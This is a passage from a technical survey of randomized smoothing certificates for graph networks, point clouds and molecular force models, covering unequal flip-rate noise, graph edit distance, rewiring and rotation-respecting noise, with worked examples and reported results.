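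| Flip 10% of all pairs | 4,750 | 366,000 | 3.5 | 270 |
| Add 0.1% of missing edges, delete 80% of real ones | 1,060 | 3,700 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

A single flip rate of 0.1% would leave the graph almost intact, but certifying robustness to even one changed edge would require ρ above 0.9995. With unequal rates, most edges in the noisy graph are still false, but a classifier can tolerate this because it also uses the words in each paper.

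Larger graphs are harder to smooth because the number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed, another citation network, has 19,717 papers and 44,324 edges. The same unequal rates would add 194,000 false edges and leave 8,900 of the real ones. The rate for adding edges therefore has to fall as the graph grows, which weakens the guarantee against added edges.

### The certificate for two flip rates

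The noise comes from Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. It turns each 0 into a 1 with probability p₊ and each 1 into a 0 with probability p₋, independently for every entry. Suppose an attacker adds r_a edges and deletes r_d. As with replacement noise, the unchanged entries cancel from the likelihood ratio, and only the changed ones matter:

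| Attacker's change | Noisy entry | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds an edge | 1, the attacker's value | p₊ | 1 − p₋ |
| adds an edge | 0, the original value | 1 − p₊ | p₋ |
| deletes an edge | 0, the attacker's value | p₋ | 1 − p₊ |
| deletes an edge | 1, the original value | 1 − p₋ | p₊ |

Switching a noisy entry from the original value to the attacker's multiplies the likelihood ratio by

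(1 − p₊)(1 − p₋) / (p₊p₋).

This factor is the same for an added edge and a deleted one. The likelihood ratio of a whole noisy graph therefore depends only on how many of the changed entries have the attacker's value. That number lies between 0 and r_a + r_d, so there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions of constant likelihood ratio, regardless of the graph's size. The rest of the calculation is the same as for replacement noise.

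Lee and colleagues' method needed up to (d + 1)² regions for d entries, which is on the order of N⁴ for a graph with N nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues also extended their count to entries with more than two values. The extended count gives the same ImageNet certificates in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Chen and colleagues used a similar shortcut for text five years later.

The factor equals 1 when p₊ + p₋ = 1. Each noisy entry then has the same distribution whether the original was a 0 or a 1. The smoothed classifier is therefore constant, which makes the radius unlimited but useless.

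For the rates in the Cora-ML example, p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8, the calculation gives these requirements:

| Changed edges | ρ must exceed, if all are additions | ρ must exceed, if all are deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 0.946 |

An edge that the attacker adds survives the noise in 20% of copies, whereas noise alone would create it in only 0.1%. Its presence is therefore strong evidence of the attack, and the worst-case classifier errs whenever it appears. An edge that the attacker deletes would have been missing from 80% of the noisy copies anyway, so its absence is weak evidence. Because of this difference, the certificate has separate budgets for additions and deletions.

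### Certified changes to attributes and edges

Bojchevski and colleagues compared several noises on the attributes of Cora-ML. Their version of the data has 2,810 papers and 2,879 possible words, of which an average paper contains 51. The base classifier was a graph convolutional network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. They drew a million noisy copies, set α to 0.01, and averaged the largest certified number of changes over the nodes:

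| Noise on the attributes | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Masking that keeps 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Equal flip rates of 0.1 were the highest that kept accuracy reasonable, since they already add about 280 false words to each paper. An addition rate of 0.01 adds only 28, which allows a much higher deletion rate. Unequal rates therefore certify more additions and more deletions. In a comparison of several such settings, ordinary accuracy differed by at most 2%, and some noise on the attributes improved it.

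In the last row, the noise only deletes words, so a word that the attacker adds can never appear in a noisy copy of the original. The worst-case classifier can therefore mislabel every copy that contains it. All k added words disappear with probability 0.8^k, which falls below one half at k = 4, so the certificate can cover at most three additions, even if the vote is unanimous.

Unequal rates also help with other sparse data. On black-and-white MNIST digits, where most pixels are background, lowering p₊ from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping p₋ at 0.2 certified many more deletions and no fewer additions.

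Robustness was harder to certify against changed edges than against changed attributes, and hardest against added edges. A paper in this version of Cora-ML has fewer than six neighbours on average, so a few false ones can outweigh them. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed attributes, while APPNP, which spreads predictions over a wider neighbourhood, was the most robust to changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models is really robust, especially to changes in the edges.

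The noise can use different rates for edges and attributes, and the certificate then has four budgets. The number of regions is the product of the two separate counts, which stays manageable for budgets below about 100. When Bojchevski and colleagues certified edge and attribute changes together on Cora-ML, they set p₊ to 0.00002 for both matrices and p₋ to 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for attributes. Certified robustness was slightly lower than for one kind alone, and additions were again harder to certify. At those edge rates, certifying even one added edge requires ρ above 0.99998.

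Small graphs tolerate a higher addition rate. The MUTAG dataset contains 188 molecules, classified by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Bojchevski and colleagues used rates of 0.2 and 0.4 on this dataset and certified a large share of the graphs against both additions and deletions.

### Certifying a graph that may already be corrupted

Attackers can often add edges more easily than they can remove them, for instance by following strangers on a social network. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that a certificate for deletions is still useful, because the observed graph may already contain the attacker's edges, and deleting them would recover the clean graph. If the prediction on the observed graph has a certificate for up to 20 deletions, and the attacker added no more than 20 edges, the clean graph would have received the same label.

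The argument is sound, but it offers a check after an attack rather than protection beforehand. If an attacker changes a label, that label has no sufficient certificate on the altered graph, so the user learns only that the prediction is unsafe. An attacker can also try to reduce the number of certified predictions. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does this. It starts with random sets of edge changes, keeps the most damaging, and combines and mutates them over many rounds. Because it needs only the model's outputs, it can target the share of certified nodes as easily as accuracy. When targeting accuracy, the attack lowered it by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. These results do not contradict the certificates, but a high certified share on a clean graph may not stay high after an attacker changes the graph.

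### From changed entries to graph edit distance

The same graph can have many adjacency matrices, because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. For example, the paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 are the same graph with the nodes numbered differently, but they have no edge in common, so turning one into the other takes three deletions and three insertions.

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one graph into some renumbering of the other. It does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, so the distance between the two paths is zero. Computing graph edit distance is NP-hard because it requires finding the best renumbering.

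A certificate for changed entries also covers this distance if the smoothed model respects renumbering (see the first section). Sparsity-aware noise and majority voting both do, and so does a graph neural network that combines neighbours' features in a way that does not depend on their order, such as a sum. In an undirected graph, the noise must be sampled once per pair of nodes so that the matrix stays symmetric. Schuchardt and colleagues count a node as certified only if its label is correct and moves with the node when the numbering changes.

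Unequal flip rates break one symmetry of equal-rate noise, the exchange of 0 and 1. In an adjacency matrix, this exchange connects exactly the pairs that were unconnected before, and no task on citation networks requires the same answer for both graphs. The loss matters more for attributes whose coding is arbitrary. If a column records one of two equally common categories, switching which category is coded as 1 changes the noise and may change the prediction. Equal rates for that column would solve the problem without affecting the symmetry under renumbering, because renumbering moves whole rows of the attribute matrix and never mixes its columns.

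### Different prices for insertions and deletions

Some changes are harder for an attacker than others. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore give each kind of edit its own price:

edit cost = c_X⁺ · (attributes inserted) + c_X⁻ · (attributes deleted) + c_A⁺ · (edges inserted) + c_A⁻ · (edges deleted).

A kind of edit with infinite cost is not allowed. The prediction is safe at a budget ε if the certificate covers every combination of edits with total cost at most ε.

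In their main graph experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues allowed only changes to edges. They used a graph convolutional network and a million noisy copies, with flip rates p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8. Raising the edit cost of insertions greatly increased certified accuracy on Cora-ML at a given budget, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for attributes, for two other architectures and on Citeseer, another citation network. In their view, this suggests that insertions are much more effective at changing a model's predictions.

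However, the noise alone would produce this pattern for any model. With a budget of 4 and all edit costs equal to 1, the worst case is four insertions, for which the table of requirements above gives a ρ threshold of 0.997. If inserting an edge costs 4, the attacker can make only one insertion or four deletions, and the threshold drops to 0.794. If deleting an edge costs 4 instead, the attacker can still make four insertions, so the threshold stays at 0.997. The smoothing experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

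Better evidence comes from deterministic certificates, which analyse the network's weights and use no noise. Schuchardt and colleagues extended several of these to allow different costs for insertions and deletions. With one of them, certified accuracy on Citeseer at a budget of 25 rose from 6.6% to 23.4% when the cost of inserting an attribute went from 1 to 4. Raising the deletion cost again made no noticeable difference. Insertions had also been more effective than deletions in earlier attacks on graph networks.

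The pattern does not hold for every task. On PROTEINS, where a model assigns one label to a whole graph, certified accuracy in one comparison was 61.2% when the edit cost of deleting an edge was four times that of inserting one, and 55.6% when the costs were reversed. Several explanations are possible, because these graphs are much smaller and denser than Cora-ML and the network pools information from the entire graph.

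### Rewiring the noisy graph

The most direct recent improvement leaves the noise unchanged and repairs the noisy graph before classification, much as a denoiser does for images. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes and adds edges between nodes with very similar ones. The cut-offs depend on how many edges are false and how many are missing, which it estimates from p₊, p₋ and the density of the training graph. Of the three similarity measures it compares, the best learns which attributes predict an edge.

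The rewiring counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues applies unchanged, but it covers only changes to edges. An attacker who could also change attributes would change the similarities and therefore the rewired graph.

Lai and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies with α = 0.001. They kept the test nodes out of the training graph, because a model that has seen the whole clean graph can appear robust by memorizing it. With p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 0.8, rewiring gave these results:

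| Graph | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, rewired | Certified at 20 deletions, noise only | Certified at 20 deletions, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 78.1% | 79.3% | 48.8% | 61.4% |
| Citeseer | 70.0% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| PubMed | 78.8% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 66.2% |

The reported gains for added edges are far larger, at more than 400%, but they are relative to a classifier that did no better than guessing. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, a prediction is certified against 20 added edges if ρ exceeds 0.978. On Cora-ML, rewiring reached 75.0% clean accuracy and 71.2% certified accuracy at 20 additions. Without rewiring, both were 14.0%, about what guessing among seven labels would give, and certified accuracy was the same at every radius. On PubMed, the graphs without rewiring did not fit into memory.

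At these rates, the noise also adds about 790,000 false edges to Cora-ML and leaves 3,200 real ones, so only 0.4% of the edges in a noisy copy are real. After rewiring, 92% of edges connect papers with the same label, compared with 85% in the original graph. Much of the rewired graph's structure must therefore come from the papers' words. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy was identical at 0 and at 20 added edges, which also suggests that the predictions hardly depend on the edges. This result needs to beat a baseline network trained on the attributes alone, which would have an unlimited certificate against changes to the edges because it ignores them.

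### Discarding uncertain votes

*AuditVotes* also discards noisy copies on which the network has low confidence and takes the vote among the rest. With rewiring, this filtering raised the reported certified accuracy at 20 deletions on Cora-ML from 61.4% to 66.7%. According to its theorem, the usual certificate remains valid for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph, provided ρ is measured among the retained copies.

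A graph with two relevant pairs of nodes disproves this. Let p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6. The first pair has no edge until the attacker adds one, and the second has an edge that the attacker leaves alone. The base classifier returns B if the first pair has an edge in the noisy copy and A otherwise:

| Noisy copy | Result | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
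| Edge in the first pair | B | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No edge in either pair | A | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Edge in the second pair only | discarded | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Before the attack, A gets 71% of the retained votes. At these rates, the theorem certifies a prediction against one added edge whenever ρ exceeds 0.667, so it certifies this one. But after the attack, A gets only 47% and loses.

Khilji and colleagues found the same error for filtered Gaussian noise, and their repair works here too. It counts the discarded copies in the total, which gives A a share of 0.48 and B a share of 0.20, and the certificate is correctly denied. Until someone recomputes the results this way, the gains from the filter are not certified. The gains from rewiring alone are unaffected.

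### Splitting the edges into groups

Lai and colleagues also applied rewiring to GNNCert, a method that uses no random noise. GNNCert assigns each edge to one of several groups by a fixed hash of the identifiers of the two nodes it connects. The base classifier predicts a label from each group's subgraph, and each prediction counts as one vote. The vote counts give an exact certificate, as with Hammoudeh and Lowd's groups of pixels. With 20 groups on Cora-ML, rewiring raised clean accuracy from 68.3% to 77.0%, and certified accuracy against seven edge changes of any kind from 65.1% to 74.2%.

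Splitting also suits graphs too large for random additions. In an Amazon product network with 2.4 million nodes, an addition rate of 0.001 would give every node about 2,400 false neighbours. AGNNCert, a related method, had a clean accuracy of 84.2% on that network and certified 83.4% of test nodes against 20 edge changes.

The drawback is that the hash depends on the node identifiers. If these are row numbers, renumbering the nodes moves edges to other groups and can change the vote, so the certificate covers changed entries but not graph edit distance. Identifiers that stay with their nodes, such as product codes, avoid the problem when only the order of the rows changes.

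## Point clouds and molecules: noise that respects rotation

A point cloud is a list of points in space, such as the positions that a laser scanner records on the surface of an object. A molecule has the same form, with an atom at each point. Rotating either one changes almost every coordinate but leaves the object the same, so a classifier should return the same label. A network that predicts the force on each atom should return the same forces, rotated with the molecule.

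Gaussian noise suits point clouds and molecules because it is equally strong in every direction. If the network and the output rule also respect rotation, an ordinary ℓ2 certificate covers every rotated copy of the inputs in its ball. In published experiments, the certified changes are small for point clouds and tiny for molecules.

### Distance after alignment

One cloud has the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another has the points (0, 1.1) and (0, −1.1). The ℓ2 distance between the two lists of points is 2.10. But the second cloud is the first one rotated by a quarter turn and enlarged by 10%, and undoing the rotation reduces the distance to 0.14.

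Schuchardt and colleagues argue that robustness should refer to the smaller number. For a distance d and a group of transformations g, they define the aligned distance as

d̂(x, x′) = the smallest value of d(x, g•x′) over all g in the group.

This definition follows from three requirements. Transforming x′ must not change the new distance d̂, d̂ must never exceed the old distance d, and d̂ must be as large as the first two requirements allow. Any function that meets the first two satisfies d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, g•x′) ≤ d(x, g•x′) for every g, so it cannot exceed the minimum of d(x, g•x′) over g. That minimum also meets the first two requirements, so it is the only solution.

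Comparisons between outputs must also account for rotation. Suppose an attacker changes x slightly to y, then rotates the result and submits g•y. A fair comparison rotates the predicted forces back before comparing them with the forces at x. An equivariant model returns f(g•y) = g•f(y), and rotating this back gives f(y). The ordinary certificate already limits the difference between f(x) and f(y), so the rotation doesn't help the attacker.

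The group should contain only transformations that don't change the correct label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a digit classifier should not ignore rotation. Reflection can also change the label, because a drug molecule and its mirror image can have different effects in the body.

### Why Gaussian noise respects every isometry

By the test in the first section, additive noise respects every translation, and it respects a rotation or reflection Q if Qz has the same distribution as the noise z. The density of Gaussian noise is proportional to

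exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)),

so it depends only on the length of z. A rotation or reflection changes neither lengths nor volumes, so Qz has the same density as z. Every Euclidean isometry combines such a map with a translation, so Gaussian noise respects them all.

Laplace noise and uniform noise on a cube fail this test, as earlier sections noted. The table gives the density of three noises in the plane at the point (1, 0) and at the same point after a 45-degree turn:

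| Noise | Density at (1, 0) | Density at (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| Uniform, λ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.309 |

Such a difference can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Suppose the input is a single point at (1, 0), and a rotation-invariant base classifier returns "near" if the noisy point lies within 1.19 of the origin and "far" otherwise. Under uniform noise with λ = 1, "near" gets 51% of the vote. Rotating the input by 45 degrees lowers that share to 47%, so the smoothed classifier returns "far" instead.

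### The Herschel–Maxwell theorem

By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, only Gaussian noise has both independent coordinates and a distribution that no rotation changes. John Herschel used the argument in 1850 for measurement errors, and James Clerk Maxwell used it in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules.

For two coordinates with a continuous density the proof is short. Independence, together with the symmetry between the axes, means that the joint density is f(a)·f(b) for some function f. Rotating the point (a, b) onto the first axis must not change the density, so

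f(a) · f(b) = f(√(a² + b²)) · f(0).

Dividing both sides by f(0)² and taking logarithms gives L(a²) + L(b²) = L(a² + b²), where L(s) = log(f(√s)/f(0)). The only continuous solutions are L(s) = −ks for a constant k, so f(a) is proportional to exp(−ka²).

Molecules don't need noise with independent coordinates, so the theorem does not require Gaussian noise for them. A rotation turns every atom in the same way and never mixes the coordinates of different atoms. Drawing each atom's noise independently from the same spherical distribution, such as a uniform distribution on a small ball, is therefore enough to respect rotation, reflection, translation and reordering. The noise strength can also depend on the chemical element, because each atom keeps its element label when the order changes.

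An example is noise whose density for each point is proportional to exp(−‖z‖/λ), where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of that point's displacement. The likelihood-ratio argument for Laplace noise also applies here, and it certifies a radius of at least −λ log(2(1 − ρ)) for the total distance moved, summed over all points. In three dimensions this noise has σ = 2λ per coordinate, so the bound at ρ = 0.99 is 1.96σ. Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of 2.33σ at the same ρ, which also holds for the total distance because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds it. The first noise guarantees more only once ρ reaches about 0.999, so Gaussian noise remains the convenient default.

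### Matching the output rule

The first section listed the symmetries that each output rule keeps. The rules also differ in what they certify, which matters for vectors such as forces:

| Output rule | Output symmetries it keeps | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | reordering | the label does not change |
| Mean | all affine maps, including rotations | a range for each number, if the outputs have known bounds |
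| Elementwise median | reordering, and rescaling or shifting each number | a range for each number, without known bounds |
| Center smoothing | every isometry of the output distance | a limit on how far the prediction moves |

If the prediction is the median of each coordinate, it may not rotate with the outputs. For example, the outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) give the prediction (0, 0). Rotating the outputs 45 degrees counterclockwise moves them to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), which give the prediction (0, 0.71). Rotating the original prediction instead leaves it at (0, 0).

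The mean respects rotation, but its standard certificate requires bounded outputs, and forces have no natural bounds. Clipping the length of each force vector provides a bound and preserves the symmetry because the vector's direction doesn't change, whereas clipping each component to a fixed range would break the symmetry.

Center smoothing avoids the problem. The algorithm approximates the centre of the smallest ball by picking the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. An isometry leaves these distances unchanged, so the algorithm picks the same sample after a rotation. The certified limit lies between the median and the largest sampled distance from the prediction, so widely varying base outputs can make it large even if the smoothed prediction hardly moves.

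### Certified accuracy on point clouds

Schuchardt and colleagues tested classification on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. They sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and scaled the cloud to fit in a sphere of radius 1. The base classifiers were PointNet, which processes each point separately before pooling the results, and DGCNN, which also links each point to its nearest neighbours. They trained both classifiers on noisy clouds and used 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate.

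At σ = 0.05, ordinary accuracy was 88% for the smoothed PointNet classifier and 90.4% for the smoothed DGCNN classifier. At σ = 0.2, both were more than 80% accurate, and DGCNN had clearly higher certified accuracy. At σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy fell to 75.5% for PointNet and 79.9% for DGCNN, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 points higher.

Neither network is rotation-invariant, so these guarantees cover reordering the points but not rotating the object. They also cover only small changes to the whole cloud. At σ = 0.2, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify is 0.64. If an attacker moves all 1,024 points equally far, the guarantee covers moves of only 0.02 per point, or 2% of the sphere's radius. By comparison, the noise typically moves each point by 0.35.

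3DVerifier, which analyses the network's weights and works only for PointNet, can certify larger radii than smoothing. Its average certified ℓ2 radius is 0.959. Smoothing cannot reach that radius at any of the noise levels tested, since its ceiling at σ = 0.25 is 0.80. PointNet ignores the order of the points, so the 3DVerifier guarantee also covers reordering. Smoothing remains useful for DGCNN and other architectures that 3DVerifier can't handle.

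Randomized smoothing can certify point clouds against ℓ2 attacks, although Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) argue in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* that it does not apply to them. They say that smoothing relies on a fixed input size and that small movements can trigger changes in preprocessing, such as the removal of outliers. But an ℓ2 attack leaves the number of points unchanged, and any preprocessing after the noise counts as part of the base classifier. The preprocessing objection does hold for steps before the noise. For example, the ModelNet40 certificates cover changes to the scaled cloud, but moving one outlying point in the raw scan could change the scale of the whole object.

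FreqCert uses no noise in its vote. It links neighbouring points into a graph, groups the points by the graph frequencies at which they respond most strongly, and takes a majority vote over the groups. The attacker may move every point by up to ε, so every group can change. A guarantee against this attacker needs both stable groups and a limit on how much the base classifier's output can change when points move. Smoothing gets that limit from the noise.

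### Forces on atoms

The molecular experiments used MD17, a set of simulations of eight small molecules. Schuchardt and colleagues trained DimeNet++, a network that respects rotations, on 1,000 configurations of each molecule. They smoothed it with Gaussian noise of σ = 1 femtometre (fm) and used center smoothing for the forces. The certificates hold with 99% confidence and limit the average change in force per atom when the aligned ℓ2 distance is at most 2 fm. They repeated the test with two other networks:

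| Network | Average test error, in kcal/mol/Å | Certified limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| DimeNet++ | 0.19 to 0.74 | 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error |
| SchNet | 0.51 to 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45 to 1.4 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

These limits are less impressive than they look because the noise is tiny on a molecular scale. A femtometre is about the radius of a proton, and a carbon–hydrogen bond is 109,000 fm long. At room temperature, a hydrogen atom moves more than 1,000 fm in half a femtosecond, a common time step in simulations. Even rounding is visible at this scale, since 32-bit coordinates near 5 Å are spaced 0.05 fm apart.

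The true forces hardly change over such distances either. Stretching a carbon–hydrogen bond by 2 fm changes the force on each of the two atoms by about 0.014 kcal/mol/Å. SphereNet's limits are at least 25 times that, which suggests that its predictions change abruptly over very small distances. SphereNet is more accurate than SchNet, but its limits are more than ten times worse, so test accuracy is a poor indicator of this kind of stability.

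Schuchardt and colleagues also tried noise of 10 and 100 fm. Both the certified distance and the limit on the change in force grew roughly in proportion to σ. If the growth were exactly proportional, the limits for DimeNet++ at 100 fm would be about 8 to 50 times its test error, for position changes of only 200 fm. The networks were not trained on noisy positions. Doing so might help, but only so much, because the correct force itself changes by about 70 kcal/mol/Å when an atom moves 0.1 Å (10,000 fm) along a carbon–hydrogen bond. A good force model has to be sensitive at that scale, and heavy smoothing would blur the forces that a simulation needs.

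### Certifying an average

The mean is a simpler rule than center smoothing, and recent work gives it better certificates. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, study networks that output a single number. They estimate the variance C of the base outputs under Gaussian noise. The smoothed prediction then moves by at most ε within an ℓ2 radius of

σ √(log(1 + ε²/C)).

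The proof replaces the Neyman–Pearson classifier with a worst-case function whose deviation from its mean is proportional to the likelihood ratio minus one. It does not require known bounds on the outputs. The radius is 1.27σ when the outputs' standard deviation is half the tolerance ε, and falls to 0.10σ when the standard deviation is ten times ε.

Measuring the gradient of the smoothed prediction helps most in the second case. If G is the length of that gradient, the prediction moves within radius R by at most

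R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

When the outputs are ten times as spread out as the tolerance and the gradient is zero, the radius rises from 0.10σ to 0.37σ. The gradient accounts for the steady trend in the outputs, so the proof has to bound only the remaining variation.

Zhang and Frank tested this on a rotation-equivariant network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees and 100 test images. They also used the known range of the angles. The mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.210 with the gradient and 0.090 without it. It was 0.120 with α-smoothing, an earlier method that measures only how often outputs fall inside an acceptable range. For estimating age from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient method and 0.82 with α-smoothing.

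These certificates are statistically weaker than those for classifiers, because their confidence intervals become exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. In one test on 100 images, an attack broke the guarantee inside the certified radius for two of them, which is within the failure rate the method allows.

Averaging angles as plain numbers also breaks rotational symmetry where the scale wraps around. Outputs of 179 and −179 degrees describe nearly the same orientation, but their mean is 0 degrees, which points the opposite way. Averaging the directions as vectors in the plane would avoid this.

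Applying the variance certificate to the component of an atom's force in each direction shows that the mean force moves by at most √(κ(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)), where κ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ of the noisy forces. A rotation Q changes Σ to QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the bound does not depend on the choice of axes, unlike separate error bars for the x, y and z components. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses the same transformation rule to describe the uncertainty of predicted forces.

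### Using the symmetry inside the proof

Aligning the inputs extends an existing certificate to more inputs. The proof can also use the symmetry, since an invariant base classifier cannot be the half-space that defines the ordinary worst case. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) works out how much this adds to the certificate.

Suppose a single point lies in the plane, very close to the centre of rotation, with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8. The ordinary worst-case classifier errs beyond a straight line at distance 0.42, so the certified radius is 0.42. A rotation-invariant classifier can use only the distance from the centre, so the worst one errs outside a circle of radius 0.90. The point has to move 0.73 before half of its noisy copies fall outside that circle, which raises the certified radius to 0.73. Schuchardt and Günnemann report the same improvement,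 from 0.4 to 0.73, for clouds whose coordinates have a combined ℓ2 norm of 0.01.

This advantage nearly disappears for real clouds. In their data the average length was 10.67 for digits drawn as points in the plane and 19.17 for ModelNet40, far larger than any σ that kept accuracy above 50%. At that size, the part of the circle near the input is almost a straight line. In tests with randomly perturbed and rotated clouds, they found no case that only the stronger proof could certify.

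For translations, the stronger proof gives the same result as alignment. Both certify a change if its ℓ2 length is below σΦ⁻¹(ρ) after the average displacement is subtracted from every point. Shifting all 1,024 points of a cloud by 0.05 in the same direction produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.6, which is too large for any certificate in the experiments above, but the length is zero after the subtraction.

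Alignment alone makes a large difference. With σ = 0.1, Schuchardt and Günnemann added random changes of length 0.1 to each cloud and then rotated it by up to 10 degrees. Under the ordinary certificate, the share of correct and certified predictions fell almost to zero at 2 degrees. Rotating an average digit that far moves it by 0.37, while 10,000 noisy copies can certify a distance of at most 0.32. With alignment, the share hardly changed across all the angles tested. The simple method is therefore sufficient in practice, and it also covers reflections and reordering, for which Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive the stronger proof.

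### Rotation-invariant networks under noise

All of this needs a base network that respects rotation and still works on noisy inputs. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten networks on five collections of objects. They measured drift, the drop in similarity between a network's internal features for clean and noisy clouds as σ rises from 0.005 to 0.05. These are some of the results on ModelNet40:

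| Network | Built-in rotational symmetry | Drift under noise |
|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | none | 0.105 |
| PointNet | none | 0.143 |
| VN-DGCNN | equivariant features | 0.154 |
| VN-PointNet | equivariant features | 0.332 |
| RIConv | invariant | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | invariant | 0.537 |

The invariant networks were among the most sensitive to noise in four of the five collections. They describe each point relative to local axes computed from its neighbours, and noise tilts those axes. Aligning each cloud with its principal axes before classification had the same drawback. Schuchardt and Günnemann built their invariant classifiers this way, averaging the outputs over all possible poses.

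A smoothed classifier needs a high ρ, so this sensitivity could cancel the benefit of the symmetry. However, base classifiers for smoothing are normally trained on noisy clouds, and the networks in the table were not. When Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the networks on rotated, noisy and partly hidden clouds, with a penalty for changes in the features, the accuracy of RIConv++ on noisy clouds rose by 45 to 53 points, more than that of any other network. Their strongest noise was only a quarter of the σ = 0.2 used for the ModelNet40 certificates, so the comparison most relevant to smoothing, at that higher noise level, is missing.

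*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues, on the contrary, that equivariance helps against attacks because averaging over transformations smooths a network's gradients. The two findings are compatible, because equivariance itself may help while a particular way of building it into the network makes the features fragile.

### Random rotations and scalings as noise

Smoothing can also apply a random transformation instead of adding noise to each coordinate. Suppose the noise turns an object about the vertical axis by a Gaussian random angle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The angles of successive turns about the same axis add, so the one-dimensional Gaussian certificate applies to the angle. At ρ = 0.9, it covers any turn about that axis of up to 12.8 degrees. It does not cover attacks that move individual points.

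Random scaling works the same way, using the logarithm of the scale factor. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2, then at ρ = 0.9 the certificate covers rescaling to between 77% and 129% of the original size. Unlike additive noise, random scaling respects changes of scale.

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that transformation noise preserves a symmetry if every random transformation commutes with it, meaning that the order in which the two are applied doesn't matter. Scaling, for example, commutes with rotation. A random turn about the vertical axis commutes with other turns about that axis but not with tilting the object.

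This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a uniformly random rotation does not commute with a given rotation Q. But rotating the input by Q first does not change the distribution of the randomly rotated object, so the vote is the same for the original and rotated inputs.

This offers a way to certify networks that only approximately respect rotation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) trained a force model that learns the symmetry instead of having it built in, and the model performed about as well as equivariant networks. But the alignment argument requires exact equivariance, and good accuracy doesn't guarantee even approximate equivariance. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a test that rotates a 13-atom cluster into eight random orientations. One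 model failed the test completely, although it was more accurate than another that passed. The error appeared only in the forces, because the cluster was nearly round and its predicted energy was the same in every orientation.

The smoothed model can be made equivariant, apart from sampling error, by adding Gaussian noise to the input and then applying a uniformly random rotation before running the network. If the network predicts forces, its output must also be rotated back. This works for any network. The Gaussian certificate still holds because the random rotation does not depend on the input, so it counts as part of a randomized base model.

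The network must now classify inputs in every orientation, which can lower ρ. When Chowdhury and colleagues widened the range of rotations in training, DGCNN's accuracy on a ten-class subset of ModelNet40 fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean clouds and from 87.3% to 72.0% at σ = 0.05. PointMLP, another standard network, did better after the same training, with accuracy over all the rotations tested averaging 3.7 percentage points below that of RIConv++.

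## Text under edit distance, and inputs that pair an image with text

The table by Schuchardt and colleagues applies only when an attacker cannot change the number of entries in an input, and the input is either all continuous or all discrete. It therefore doesn't cover text under edit distance, where an attacker can insert and delete words, or a photograph with a caption, which combines continuous pixel values with discrete words.

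For text, deleting random words gives a guarantee against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. For a captioned photograph, we can add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace words in the caption, but a guarantee against changes to both parts needs a joint calculation. In this section, β is the probability that the noise acts on a given token or other unit of the input.

### One insertion can change every position

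Suppose an attacker inserts an X at the front of the string ABCDEF:

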